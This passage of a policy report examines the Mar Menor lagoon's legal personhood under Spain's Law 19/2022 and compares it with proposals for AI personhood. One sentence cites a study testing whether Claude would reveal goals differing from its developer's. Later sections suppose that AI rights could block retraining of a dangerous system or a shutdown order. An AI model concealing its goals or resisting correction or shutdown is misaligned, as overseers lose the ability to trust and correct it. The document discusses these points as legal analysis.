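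Teresa Vicente, who had led the campaign for the law, became the committee's president and resigned before the end of 2025. *El Mar Menor y sus derechos* (Grodira and Siyez, 2026) reports that she blamed a "blockade" by the national and regional administrations. The two administrations together hold six of the thirteen seats, so they could not outvote the seven citizens if those seven agreed. But the committee can only propose measures, and it depends on the same administrations for information and for carrying out its proposals, so they could frustrate its work without winning a vote.

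Ramón Pagán, another guardian and the president of the campaign group Pacto por el Mar Menor, says that the national environment ministry, under the Socialists, works with the guardians and calls them whenever it has something to report. He says that the People's Party government in Murcia has never contacted the lagoon's legal representatives and does not want to know that the lagoon is a person. This is one side's account, and the lack of contact he describes is odd because the region has three seats on the committee.

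The committee met on 1 October 2026 and drew up a list of questions, which it published through the local news site El Latido (*La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones*, 2026). It asked the Segura river basin authority, a national body, about works in the *ramblas*, the plan for managing the aquifers and the pumping of water from the Albujón watercourse. It asked the regional government how far Murcia had applied the farming rules in its own 2020 law, including the limits on fertiliser and crop cycles and the strips of land meant to retain nutrients. It also asked when the region would approve extra measures against nitrates.

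These are sensible questions, but it is striking that the lagoon's legal representatives had to ask them four years after Law 19/2022 was passed, and that the committee also decided to promote training for judges on the law.

The same meeting offers some evidence against Vox's warning that activists would take control of the area's economy. The citizen members wanted to ask the authorities to ban jet skis. After an "intense debate", the committee decided to gather data and send the matter to the Scientific Committee.

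### The lagoon in 2026

Vicente says the Mar Menor "has changed a lot" and that the Scientific Committee is seeing the return of species that had vanished from the lagoon and survived in aquariums until conditions improved. Pagán says the lagoon is "still in a critical situation".

The Spanish Institute of Oceanography monitors the lagoon almost in real time. *Informe de avances para Recuperar el Mar Menor* (2026), from the environment ministry (MITECO), gives its results up to 19 August. Chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of microscopic algae in the water, stood at 0.5 to 1.5 micrograms per litre in the north and south of the lagoon and slightly higher in the centre. The average in the 1980s and 1990s was 0.59. Chlorophyll reached 12.33 during the "green soup" of 2016 and 22.13 in the bloom of 2021. By this measure, most of the lagoon was in far better condition than in its worst years.

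A cloudy area known as the "white patch" has been spreading in the centre-west of the lagoon, with water up to nine times as murky as normal. Beneath it, 7 km² of vegetation has disappeared and the number of fish species has fallen from 21 to 3. In the week of 20 July, oxygen near the bed between two of the lagoon's islands fell below 2 milligrams per litre, and in places to zero. Oxygen levels recovered within days in much of the area and completely within three weeks. But the lagoon was going through a marine heatwave, with surface water close to 32.5°C, and scientists warned that the problem could return.

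A survey by local volunteers found a similar pattern, though a citizen survey is limited evidence. El Latido's *El informe de Por un Mar Vivo revela una recuperación desigual* (2026) gives the shoreline a score of 50.22 out of 100 for the summer. Protected animals appeared in record numbers, but black mud and poor visibility lowered the scores of more than 60 per cent of the areas surveyed. Two guardians could therefore give different but accurate accounts of the lagoon if one looked at returning species and the other at the middle of the lagoon.

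### Why personhood's effect is hard to isolate

Suppose the lagoon really is recovering. Several things other than its legal status could explain that, and most of them started earlier.

The national restoration plan dates from 2021. The government raised the plan's budget from €484 million to €675 million in April 2024, and by July 2026 it had spent €164.5 million, or 24.4 per cent. Restoring the basin's natural systems accounts for €449.5 million of the budget, but the government had spent only about a tenth of that. The regional government reports separately spending more than €306 million under its own 2020 law up to the end of 2025, including €197 million on environmental work (*La Región de Murcia presenta en el Congreso Nacional de Medio Ambiente*, 2026).

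Enforcement against illegal irrigation had also begun before the lagoon became a legal person. The ministry counts 9,059 hectares disconnected by July 2026, including 5,526 disconnected before the end of July 2022, two months before the law. Farmers disconnected most of the land voluntarily. The basin authority disconnected the rest under water law, which would apply in the same way if the lagoon had no rights.

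The scientists attribute the lagoon's July oxygen crisis to heat, lack of light and organic matter that had built up in the sediment over decades, and they say that water flowing in from the land did not cause it. Even perfect enforcement since 2022 would probably not have prevented it. Pollution from the land continues, however. An estimated 2,031 tonnes of nitrates entered the lagoon in the hydrological year 2024–25, 92 per cent of it through groundwater, and the total was higher than in the two previous years because more rain fell. Because rainfall affects the total, it can rise in a wet year even if farming practice has improved, or fall in a dry year without any improvement.

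Isolating the effect of legal personality would require a similar lagoon without it for comparison, or at least a long series of measurements that allowed for weather and spending. Neither exists. The ministry and two local universities agreed only in April 2026 to set up an independent evaluation of the recovery, under BOE's *Convenio entre el Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico* (2026), and its supervisory committee first met on 1 July. Piñero (2026), in *Mar Menor*, reported in December that the evaluation was only just starting. It will measure the recovery as a whole, so even a good result may not show what personhood contributed.

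A large direct effect still looks unlikely, because the committees did not exist until 2025 and the trials so far have concerned pollution from long before the law. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. The campaign collected almost 640,000 signatures and brought the lagoon international attention, which may have helped secure the extra €191 million in 2024. But the fish deaths may have led to both the money and the law, without either causing the other.

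### The reform of Murcia's own law

In September 2026 the People's Party was promoting a bill in the regional assembly to amend Law 3/2020, Murcia's law on the lagoon's recovery. The bill would reduce penalties for polluters and attach conditions to some punishments, according to *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (Calvo and Almagro, 2026). The party's spokesman insisted that everything forbidden would remain forbidden. Laura Martín, the national government's commissioner for the lagoon, said that the reform "lowers limits and relaxes requirements", according to Murcia Plaza's *Laura Martín, comisionada del Mar Menor* (2026). She works for a rival party's government, but the two disagree on substance, because a bill that lowers limits changes what is allowed as well as the penalties for breaking the rules.

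The reform matters to the lagoon's rights as a legal person because the Constitutional Court upheld them by reading them as references to rules elsewhere in the law, many of which are in Law 3/2020. The regional assembly cannot repeal the national statute that grants those rights, but by relaxing its own law it can reduce the number of breaches that anyone suing in the lagoon's name could cite.

All three guardianship bodies had opposed the bill before the assembly admitted it for debate. At its October meeting, the Committee of Representatives agreed to send the president of the assembly and the national government's delegate in Murcia another letter of opposition, this time in the name of "the Mar Menor and its basin, as a legal person".

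## The lagoon in arguments about AI personhood

Writers on AI personhood who mention the Mar Menor by name tend to be Spanish lawyers. Macanás (2023) considers robots, animals and natural places together in *Bases para la personalidad jurídica de los entes no humanos*. He works at the University of Murcia, where the campaign for the lagoon began, and published the article after parliament passed Law 19/2022 but before the Constitutional Court ruled on it.

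Macanás attributes part of the dispute to the word "personality". He suggests that many of the non-legal worries might fall away if lawyers called the status "subjecthood" instead. In his view, a legal person is whatever the legislature makes capable of holding rights, and he finds no rule or principle that excludes a lagoon or a robot. But he argues that legal relations need a will, and that only human beings have the kind of will that can legally bind anyone. Every nonhuman person therefore needs human representatives for its personality to be more than a label.

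He doubts that such legal persons would be much use. Spain already protects historic buildings without making them legal persons, and damaging a protected one can bring up to three years in prison, a heavier penalty than for some injuries to people.

English-language work cites rivers more often than the lagoon. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, cite the Whanganui, the Atrato in Colombia and the Magpie in Quebec. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. Gellers, in *Rights for Robots*, draws on animal rights and the rights of nature in general to determine which kinds of personhood a robot might qualify for. Claims about these rivers do not always apply to the lagoon, which has no indigenous guardians.

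Two Spanish papers on AI itself are sceptical of AI personhood. *Legal personality and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI personality is unnecessary and cannot fit the types of legal person that Spanish law recognises. Méndez Serrano (2024) thinks the law very probably already has all it needs, once people understand what AI is and what its limits are.

### American laws against both

Some American legislators have put AI and natural features into the same statutes to deny personhood to both. Idaho acted first, with its legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). Under the resulting section of the Idaho Code, *Personhood Status* (2023), environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Companies and municipalities that were already legal persons keep their status. Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*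 that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

Utah followed in 2024 with the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted*, which forbids government entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants, nonhuman animals and several other things, including the weather. At the time, activists wanted a law recognising that the Great Salt Lake has a right to exist, according to Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*.

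The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota's 2023 law as another of the same kind, but the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines "person" for the state's code, excluding environmental elements, AI, animals and inanimate objects. Liebman notes that legislators removed the original wording, which would have forbidden anyone to grant personhood to any of these.

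According to The Regulatory Review, at least nine states had such laws or bills by June 2026. Washington State's bill was a response to a November 2024 vote in the city of Everett that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill's list of entities barred from legal personhood includes AI and matches Utah's. The Regulatory Review adds that in most of the nine states, nobody debated AI consciousness as a separate question.

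So these statutes are poor evidence about AI. Like the Spanish law, they rest on the assumption that a legislature may give or withhold legal personality as it sees fit. Utah's sponsor said of his bill, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", yet its list of things denied personhood leaves out corporations, which remain legal persons in Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has sued over the law, arguing that the legislature cannot dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

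### What the lagoon proves

The argument from the lagoon to AI has three steps:

1. A legislature can make a legal person of something that is not human.
2. A legal person needs no mind or will of its own.
3. So the lack of a mind does not prevent a legislature from making an AI system a legal person.

The example of a company would support the same conclusion, but critics can answer that a company is a group of people. Chesterman uses this point to reject the analogy between companies and AI. He argues that a company's decisions can be traced to its human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose actions even its makers may not understand. The lagoon is a useful example because, like an AI system, it is not a group of people.

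The traditional theory of legal personality supports the argument. Liebman traces it to the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who in 1909 defined a person as a subject of legal rights and duties, and added that having either was enough. By that definition, the lagoon can be a person even if, as the Spanish dissenters objected, it has no duties. The philosopher Richard Tur called personhood an "empty slot" that anything capable of rights or duties can fill.

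The legal theorist Visa Kurki rejects this simple picture. In his "bundle theory", personhood is a cluster of features, such as being able to sue, to own property, to count as the victim of a crime and to be liable for harm. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. The lagoon has some of them, since anyone can sue in its name and a criminal court has called it a victim, but it owns nothing and is not liable for anything under the statute. Kurki also denies that bodies of water can hold rights, because they are not sentient and, in his view, lack the ultimate value that sentient beings have. If he is right, the lagoon is a bad precedent for a mindless AI. Macanás replies that this is a moral test, which a legislature may adopt or ignore. That seems correct as a description of Spanish law, because parliament ignored the test and the Constitutional Court upheld the statute.

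Alexander and colleagues, two lawyers and a philosopher, attack the second step differently. They say the legal person in the river cases is an organisation, not the river itself. The organisation is a set of rights and duties that the law gives to a group of humans in relation to the river. By repealing a statute, a parliament can abolish the legal person but not the river, so the two cannot be the same thing.

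The provincial court in Murcia treated the Mar Menor as a crime victim before its Committee of Representatives existed, which is a problem for anyone who identifies the legal person with its governing body. But the lagoon could do nothing with its status until the committee existed, as Macanás would have predicted. Alexander and colleagues could also reply that the person is the legal arrangement itself, which the statute had already created. On either account, the arrangement needs human beings to work, and an AI person on the same model would need them too.

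Even if all three steps are correct, they show only that a legislature may make an AI system a legal person, without giving it a reason to do so. The same steps would also allow it to make the weather a legal person. According to Chesterman, most states could give AI legal personality, none has to, and all should refrain for now.

### Protecting an AI and making it pay

Chesterman divides the possible reasons for granting legal personality into instrumental ones, where personality is a convenience, and inherent ones, where the entity deserves recognition for its own sake. Macanás similarly distinguishes personality for robots, which is mainly meant to provide someone to hold liable, from personality for animals or natural places, which is meant to protect them.

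The best-known proposal of the first sort came from the European Parliament. In a 2017 resolution, it asked the European Commission to consider a status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Alexander and colleagues stress that this had a practical purpose, which was to ensure that victims could claim compensation when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault. In 2018, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected to the proposal in an open letter.

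The Mar Menor has no duties and no property, so it is no precedent for holding an AI system liable for harm. A company is a much closer model, but it also shows how legal personhood can shield those behind it from liability. Chesterman points out that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, and victims would get nothing from a car that owned nothing. Supporters can answer that the law could require every AI person to hold capital or insurance. That would protect victims, but a legislature can require insurance from the manufacturer directly. Chesterman recommends doing so, along with requiring traceable code and imposing strict duties of oversight.

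A less obvious instrumental reason for AI personhood is that promises to pay an AI system might be more credible if it could own assets. Alexander and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who in 2025 tested whether the AI model Claude would accept a deal to reveal that its goals differed from its developer's. They paid by donating to charities of Claude's choice. This reason supports rights to own property and make contracts, though, and the lagoon has been given neither.

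Protecting an AI system for its own sake looks closer to the protection of the lagoon, whose statute refers to "intrinsic ecological value". But an AI system has no ecological value, and its claim would more plausibly rest on having experiences. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

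If that happened, the lagoon's kind of personality would be poor protection. Alexander and colleagues give two reasons, besides the fact that the person would not be the AI system itself. First, rights of this kind are derogable, which means the state can reduce or abolish them when policy changes. Spain's parliament could repeal Law 19/2022, but no parliament may decide that a human being is no longer a person. Second, they are the wrong rights, because an artificial person can sue and own property but has no right to liberty, and people may buy and sell a company. An AI system could therefore have guardians and standing in court and still be somebody's property.

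Alexander and colleagues distinguish *creating* a person, which a legislature does for its own purposes, from *recognising* one that already exists. They tentatively favour recognising some future humanlike systems, to keep the law coherent, but would keep today's systems as objects. People may want to marry robots, leave them money or free them from their owners, which is impossible under the law that governs objects. They observe that rivers don't raise this problem, since nobody wants to marry a river and a river makes no requests.

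The choice between object, artificial person and full recognition is probably less stark than they suggest. They note that the law protects animals' welfare while treating animals as objects. A legislature worried about AI suffering could begin with similar protections for AI systems.

### Putting "AI system" into the Spanish law

The following example is this report's own. Suppose parliament copied Articles 1, 2, 3 and 6 of Law 19/2022 but replaced the lagoon and its basin with a named AI system.

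Article 1 of a similar law for AI would have to define the person. Parliament had to choose how much of the land around the lagoon to include, but the lagoon stays in one place and a surveyor can map it. An AI model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy. Thousands of copies may run at once, each in a different conversation, and the developer may replace the file within months. The law could define the person as the file, each running copy, or the whole series of versions sold under one name. If the person is the file, a small update produces a different file with no rights, and if it is each copy, closing a program might violate a right to exist.

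Alexander and colleagues see the boundary problem as a point in favour of artificial personality, because whoever drafts the law can stipulate an answer and avoid the metaphysics. The problem therefore does not defeat the idea, but it does create a loophole, since a developer could escape the law by issuing a new version of the AI system. The lagoon's polluters cannot escape Law 19/2022 this way, because they cannot replace the lagoon.

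Article 2 gives the lagoon rights to exist and evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. Scientists can say roughly what these rights mean, because they can compare today's chlorophyll with the levels of the 1980s. An AI system has no natural course of development and no healthy earlier state. Restoring it might mean bringing back an older version with known faults. A right to conservation might prevent the developer from retraining a system that had become dangerous.

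Parliament could write a different list of rights for AI, including a right to have a model's file archived when its developer retires it. That would be cheap and might be sensible, but someone would first need a theory of what is good or bad for an AI system. The list would also face a legal problem, because the Constitutional Court upheld Article 2 by reading it as a reference to rules elsewhere in the law. Decades of environmental rules cover the lagoon, but the rules on AI mostly protect people, so on the court's reading an Article 2 for AI would refer to almost nothing.

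Article 3 establishes the lagoon's guardians. Macanás asks what would happen if the law made each pet a person and its owner the representative. The owner could take action against strangers, as owners already can, but would be unlikely to sue himself for cruelty. An AI developer representing its own system would be in the same position. Excluding the developer would help, as would appointing independent experts like those on the lagoon's Scientific Committee, but the guardians would still depend on the developer for information. The lagoon's representatives already have this problem with the public administrations, even though they can inspect the water themselves.

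Alexander and colleagues add that river guardians draw on a historical relationship between a community and its river, and that a new technology has no such relationship. The Mar Menor weakens this objection, because the citizens who hold most of the seats on its Committee of Representatives get their authority from the statute. A parliament could appoint AI guardians in the same way, but they might not know what to ask for. Macanás warns that representatives without a clear purpose become something like an oracle, presenting their own will as that of the thing they represent.

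Article 6 lets anyone sue in the lagoon's name. People who do so may disagree about tactics or penalties, but they broadly want cleaner water. Claimants for an AI system could want opposite things. A user attached to an old model might sue to stop its retirement, and a competitor might sue to block an update. The developer could even invoke the system's rights to fight a regulator's shutdown order. Courts could dismiss the weaker claims, and a legislature could restrict standing to appointed guardians, as Stone first proposed for streams. But that restriction would leave out the most important part of the Spanish law, since open standing is the only real novelty the Constitutional Court found in it.

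### A legal person that can speak and act

So far the comparison has mostly counted against AI personhood. The best reply is that an AI system, unlike the lagoon, can say what it wants. This would somewhat weaken Vidal Marín's objection that an ecosystem cannot choose for itself, because an AI system could contradict its guardians. Macanás holds that machines do not decide in the way the law requires, but he concedes that lawyers could change the definition of a decision if that were the only obstacle. His remaining objection is that programmers set a machine's code in advance and may supervise it.

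Opponents of AI personhood reply that a developer can train a system to say that it is content, or to ask for rights, and that neither statement would reveal much about its interests. Chesterman cites the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for the temptation to see moral agency in any machine that behaves socially. Defenders of AI could fairly say that upbringing shapes children's wishes too, and that courts still listen to children, but no parent can rewrite a child's wishes before the hearing. An AI system's statements might deserve some weight if independent guardians could examine how the developer had trained it. The lagoon offers no guidance on this, because it makes no statements.

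A legal person's lack of duties also matters more when it can act. A lagoon makes no decisions, so it has little need for liabilities, but an AI system can sign a user up to a contract or damage someone's property. Giving an AI system rights without liabilities, as the lagoon has, would encourage companies to blame it for harm caused by what they had built. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, which passed the state's House by 94 to 2 in March 2026, said he wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI".

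### How far the Spanish ruling would reach

Part of Judgment 142/2024 would help a parliament that wanted to make an AI system a legal person. The majority distinguished legal personality from human personality and upheld a legal person outside the Civil Code's categories. The ruling makes it harder to argue that AI personality is impossible merely because it does not fit the existing categories.

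The rest of the reasoning depends on the lagoon being part of nature. The majority relied on the Constitution's environmental clause, Article 45, and on people's dependence on healthy ecosystems for a dignified life. People do not depend on an AI system in the same way.

Supporters of legal personality for AI can reply that a parliament may pass any law the Constitution does not forbid, without a special clause authorising it. The government defended Law 19/2022 more broadly, arguing that all legal personality is a fiction for parliament to grant. That argument would cover AI, but the court did not adopt it.

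Opponents of AI personhood would have a stronger argument from dignity than Vox had against the lagoon. An AI person might speak like a human and have interests that compete with human ones, so a court could reasonably find that its legal status affects human dignity. The lagoon's status does not, because nobody will mistake a lagoon for a human being or ask a court to choose between its wishes and a person's. Much would depend on which rights the AI was given. A narrow power to hold insurance money would probably survive a challenge. A right not to be switched off would require judges to weigh an AI system's claims against those of people, and they could not rely on the environmental clause that supported the lagoon's status.
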